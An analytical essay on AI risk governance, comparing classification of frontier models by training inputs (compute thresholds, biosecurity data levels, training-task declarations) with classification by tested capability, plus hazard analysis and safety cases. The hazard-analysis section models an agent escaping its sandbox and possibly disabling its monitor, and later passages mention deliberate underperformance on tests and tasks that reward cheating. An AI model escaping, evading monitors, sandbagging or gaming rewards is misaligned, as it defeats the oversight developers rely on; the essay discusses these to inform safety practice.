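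Developers can use forecasts to decide when to widen the margin. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening its safeguards. In December 2025 it was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. In January its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the coming Codex update would reach High in cybersecurity, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. When OpenAI published the test results in February, it had been working on the safeguards for months, so its expectations had prompted much of the preparation that people usually credit to the test.

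Such forecasts can be wrong by several months, as the hacking trend was for Mythos Preview. A developer can allow for errors of that size by preparing early, but it still has to test the model to see whether the forecast was right.

OpenAI now wants to move the decision even earlier. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. The next stage of training will not have produced any scores by then, so developers would have to argue from tests of the latest saved copy of the model, from trends, and from what they know about the run.

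## Sorting risks by what goes into a model

If dangerous abilities follow from developers' choices, regulators could classify a model by those choices before anyone trains it. The EU already does this with computing power, and biosecurity researchers want to do it with data about pathogens. Training tasks are harder to use this way because leading developers publish very little about them.

### Counting operations

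The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, and assess and reduce any serious risks. A common approximation for the number of operations is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, this gives 2.5 × 10²⁴, a quarter of the EU's figure. A model with 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would slightly exceed it. Developers choose both numbers before training, so they know in advance whether the extra duties will apply.

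LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* traces the idea to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that such thresholds are likely to fail and that no government has justified the one it chose. Better data and training methods let small models outperform large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. If data matter this much, the compute that the EU counts is less informative than the data.

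The count also leaves out improvements made after training, such as longer reasoning and access to search. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these techniques bring five- to twentyfold gains. A user could also put sensitive biological data into a long prompt, which would make the count irrelevant.

Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company could use a large model to teach a smaller one that is nearly as capable but needs fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Under the US order, a developer could have avoided the stricter biological limit by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent as much computation as pretraining, so someone can change what a model does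 while barely adding to its total computation.

Defenders reply that the compute threshold is only a first filter. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) regard capability thresholds as a supplement to compute thresholds and call it misguided to debate which is better. The AI Act fits this view because, as Fenwick notes, regulators can also classify a model using indicators and benchmarks.

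A first filter can include some harmless models, but it should not miss dangerous ones. The largest version of the genome model Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, which would not cover Evo 2 even if it counted as general-purpose, but about 22 times the old US threshold for biology. The EU threshold could also cover so many models that regulators are overwhelmed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed it by the end of 2028.

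Hooker would replace the fixed number with a relative cut-off. Regulators would rank models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to the median income. Their workload would be predictable, but a relative ranking does not measure how dangerous any model is. If every model released in a year could help an attacker, regulators would still leave at least 90 per cent of them unexamined.

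OpenAI proposed limits based partly on perplexity, as InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity is e^loss, so a loss of 2 is roughly equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens. It reflects data quality as well as computation, but a developer can measure it only once training is under way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

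### Controlling data before anyone trains on it

Biology offers a better link between an input and a danger, because models trained without viral data did worse on viral tasks. At a conference in 2025 marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. Two 2026 papers turn this into a scheme of five Biosecurity Data Levels. One is Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, which appeared in *Science*. The other, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out the levels and possible controls:

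| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or escape detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people transmissible or severe | Approval of each use |
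| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known strains | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would bring their code to the data in a secure environment, and only checked results could leave. The operator could also stop them from taking away the parameters of a model they had trained there on highly hazardous data.

The scheme classifies data before any model exists, so it does not depend on a developer's honesty about training. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would make an initial classification before collecting data, and could appeal decisions.

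The controls would affect only about 1 per cent of data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Jassi Pannu, one of the scheme's designers. But Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers it an open question how broad the controls must be to stop malicious users. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a parallel system for finished tools, in which access depends on the tool's risk level and the user's legitimacy.

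Restrictions could also slow useful science. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the scheme would have worked in the first weeks of that pandemic. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. This exception answers much of the objection, but someone would first have to recognise the outbreak as significant, and early data are most valuable before that is clear.

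The scheme covers only newly created data. Anyone can already download the viral sequences that Evo 2's developers left out, which is how other researchers could retrain the model so cheaply. The scheme's designers think the most dangerous abilities will depend on laboratory measurements of what a virus does, which are expensive and still fairly scarce. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalise that far.

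A similar scheme would not work well for hacking, because it would have to restrict the ordinary programs and bug reports that programming models depend on. A regulator could still use such data to decide which models to test early, without asking anyone to remove it from training.

### Declaring data and training tasks

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, and state whether they used customers' data or synthetic data. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, and it is too coarse to sort models by risk. A reader might learn that a model was trained on data from a popular code-sharing site, but not how many descriptions of working exploits that data included.

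A declaration of reinforcement learning tasks could be more informative because each task has a goal and a check. So far, leading developers have declared little more than a sentence at a time, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic did for Opus 5. A useful declaration would give the number of tasks in each category, with separate categories for repairing, finding and exploiting flaws. It would also show how the developer classified tasks that involve more than one of these.

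Companies have commercial reasons not to disclose their training tasks, since they pay several times as much for exclusive rights to training environments. Publishing the details could also help others train a model to attack software. But an auditor could inspect the tasks confidentially and publish only the totals.

Sampling alone would not verify that a collection contains no hacking tasks. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 tasks chosen at random from a million and finds none. If 0.1 per cent of the collection were hacking tasks, the auditor would have only a 5 per cent chance of missing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the share is below 0.1 per cent, but there could still be almost 1,000 hacking tasks. A program that sorts the whole collection, with people checking samples of its decisions, would give a much stronger guarantee.

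OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines include an internal version of this. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company recommends that both AI agents and people review reinforcement learning datasets. The reviewers would mainly look for faulty tasks that reward cheating, but reading the tasks that closely would also let them record which dangerous skills each task exercises.

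### Hazard analysis

Engineers in older industries classify a machine by more than what goes into it and how it scores on tests. They start from its design and intended use, ask what could go wrong, and work out which combinations of failures would cause harm. In a fault tree, for instance, they begin with an accident and trace its possible causes backwards.

Suppose a developer is testing an agent that must not reach the internet. It reaches the internet only if it tries to escape, finds a flaw in its sandbox, and the monitoring system misses the attempt. If the agent tries to escape in 10 per cent of runs, the sandbox fails 5 per cent of the time and the monitor misses 10 per cent of attempts, the chance of an escape is

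0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005,

or one run in 2,000. The calculation shows the developer what it could change. Halving the number of escape attempts would help as much as halving the monitor's errors.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. An agent skilled enough at hacking to break out of the sandbox might also disable the monitor. If the monitor failed whenever the sandbox did, an escape would happen in one run in 200. A realistic estimate therefore depends on how good the agent is at hacking, which the developer has to measure. The analysis combines information about design, propensity and capability.

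Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that the companies replace such methods with ill-defined substitutes but keep the familiar terms. They describe how Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the everyday risks that people normally accept.

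Engineers turn such limits into requirements for particular protections. Safety Integrity Levels, for example, classify a protective system by how often it fails when needed. A level 1 system fails between 1 and 10 per cent of the time, while a level 4 system fails less than 0.01 per cent of the time. In the sandbox example, the sandbox and monitor both fail in 0.5 per cent of escape attempts, which is level 2. If they always failed at the same time, the rate would be 5 per cent, or level 1.

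Khlaaf and West find nothing comparable in the companies' frameworks. They criticise goals such as not causing a "large-scale catastrophe" for setting no acceptable probability and leaving the key words undefined. They also object that tests of general ability are weak evidence of safety in a particular use. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a specific type of aircraft for specific conditions, and there is no generic test for every kind of vehicle.

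Their criticism that probabilities are missing is hard to rebut, because OpenAI's framework quantifies severe harm but generally not how confident the company must be of preventing it.

Their method is harder to apply to a chatbot than to the military systems they mainly discuss, because a system for identifying targets has a specified use, while criminals can use a chatbot in ways nobody designed it for. But developers can still analyse hazards for a class of uses. In 2022 Khlaaf and four co-authors published a hazard analysis framework for language models that write code, and Khlaaf and West accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability evaluations.

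### Safety cases

Other industries collect such evidence in a safety case. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines this as a report that makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also draws on these industries' practice in its approach to AI safety cases.

AI companies have discussed safety cases for years. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases, using a definition from what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic thought a full case could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. It now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another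 before release.

In its September guidelines, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" of each new level of AI capability. "Emergent" here seems to mean that developers cannot fully predict what the next model will do.

The guidelines also describe how to challenge a case, as 卜淑情 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague who did not write the case looks for weaknesses and submits a dissenting report, and the training team must respond to it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one can veto the training run. Auditors must have enough access to check the evidence. If a new problem might undermine the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

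A safety case can combine inputs and measurements because its structure shows which claim each piece of evidence supports. Suppose Anthropic wanted to argue that customers could safely use Opus 5 without strong protections. It could cite the lack of hacking tasks in the model's training as evidence that the model was bad at hacking. A reviewer would then point out that the model produced working exploits in about half of its attempts on the Firefox test, a counterargument that engineers call a defeater. Anthropic would have to drop the claim of low ability and argue instead that its safeguards would stop an attacker.

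In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure that OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if fully carried out. Khlaaf and West's objection still applies to part of the plan. They insist that a safety case should show that a system meets a limit set beforehand by a separate process. At OpenAI, company leaders judge the safety case, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the company also decides how much risk is acceptable.

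### Three models, classified twice

Classifying the same models by inputs and then by ability shows where the two methods disagree.

| Model | Relevant input | Rating by inputs | Test results | Rating by measured ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Direct training to find software flaws | Higher risk for hacking | About level with the two models before it in outside tests | High, as a precaution |
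| Opus 5 | No hacking tasks, according to Anthropic | Lower risk for hacking | Found flaws in 79 per cent of targets | High enough to need strong safeguards |
| Evo 2 | No viruses that infect eukaryotes | Lower risk for virology | Almost no ability to rank mutations in viruses that infect people | Low, unless someone retrains it |

The two ratings agree for Evo 2 and GPT-5.3-Codex but not for Opus 5. A regulator relying only on inputs would have judged Opus 5 to be poor at hacking and approved it.

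Measuring Opus 5's capabilities would have revealed the danger, but not which part of the training Anthropic should change. Similarly, OpenAI could not have worked out how to make GPT-5.3-Codex less dangerous from the list of inputs alone. Earlier models scored about as well without training in finding flaws, so removing that training might not have helped. Researchers can identify the relevant choice much more confidently for Evo 2, because they added viral sequences and saw the ability improve.

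Researchers still have no general way to tell which inputs produce which abilities, and Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that filtering out one subject has unintended effects on abilities in another. Khlaaf and West state that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. Even if that is true, regulators can do little with it until someone can say how far a task must differ from the data to count as outside them. For example, the training data of the model that identified an unnamed city as Paris contained all the facts it needed, but not the answer itself.

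Knowing only some of the links between a model's inputs and its risks can still be useful. Regulators can rely on inputs more for rare biological facts, where filtering experiments have shown a clear effect, than for hacking. The Biosecurity Data Levels proposal presents its levels as hypotheses for further testing and calls for experiments that include or exclude particular datasets.

### Recording both

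A risk taxonomy could give each model two ratings for each kind of danger, one from its inputs and one from its tests. The higher rating would determine the safeguards, and a disagreement would prompt an investigation:

| | Low measured ability | High measured ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-risk inputs** | Use ordinary safeguards, and test again after any major change | Add safeguards, and find out which training produced the ability |
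| **High-risk inputs** | Keep safeguards while checking for weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance | Add safeguards, and consider whether the model needs those inputs |

The inputs also affect how much a low test score should reassure people. Suppose that, before any testing, experts would put the odds that a model can break into a network at 4 to 1 if it has practised attacks, and at 1 to 4 if it has not. Suppose also that a capable model has a 44 per cent chance of failing the test through bad luck, while an incapable one always fails. After a failure, the odds fall to

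4 × 0.44 = 1.76 for the first model, and 0.25 × 0.44 = 0.11 for the second.

The first model still has a 64 per cent chance of being capable, and the second about 10 per cent. Both have the same score, but the developer has much reason for confidence only about the second. The starting odds are invented, and real ones would be rough estimates.

Before training, developers would have to sort their training tasks by the dangerous skills those tasks exercise, record what they had filtered out, and write down how capable they expected the model to be. During training, they would have to test saved copies of the model. They would also have to publish the two ratings and let auditors see the evidence behind them. Most developers do not do these things publicly now.

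When the ratings disagreed, a developer would sometimes have to train a second version without the suspected tasks. OpenAI's guidelines already call for researchers to remove part of the training to look for the cause after serious incidents of misbehaviour, and developers could use the same method for unexpected skills. Because repeating pretraining is expensive, they could test data filters on smaller models, but the record would have to state that nobody had confirmed the effect at full scale.

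Smaller companies would find all this harder, so regulators might require the full record only for models above a compute threshold or those trained on restricted biological data. For open models, the record would describe only the version the developer released. Anyone who later trained the model on new data would need to add to the record and repeat the relevant tests, but someone who wanted a more dangerous model would have no reason to do either.
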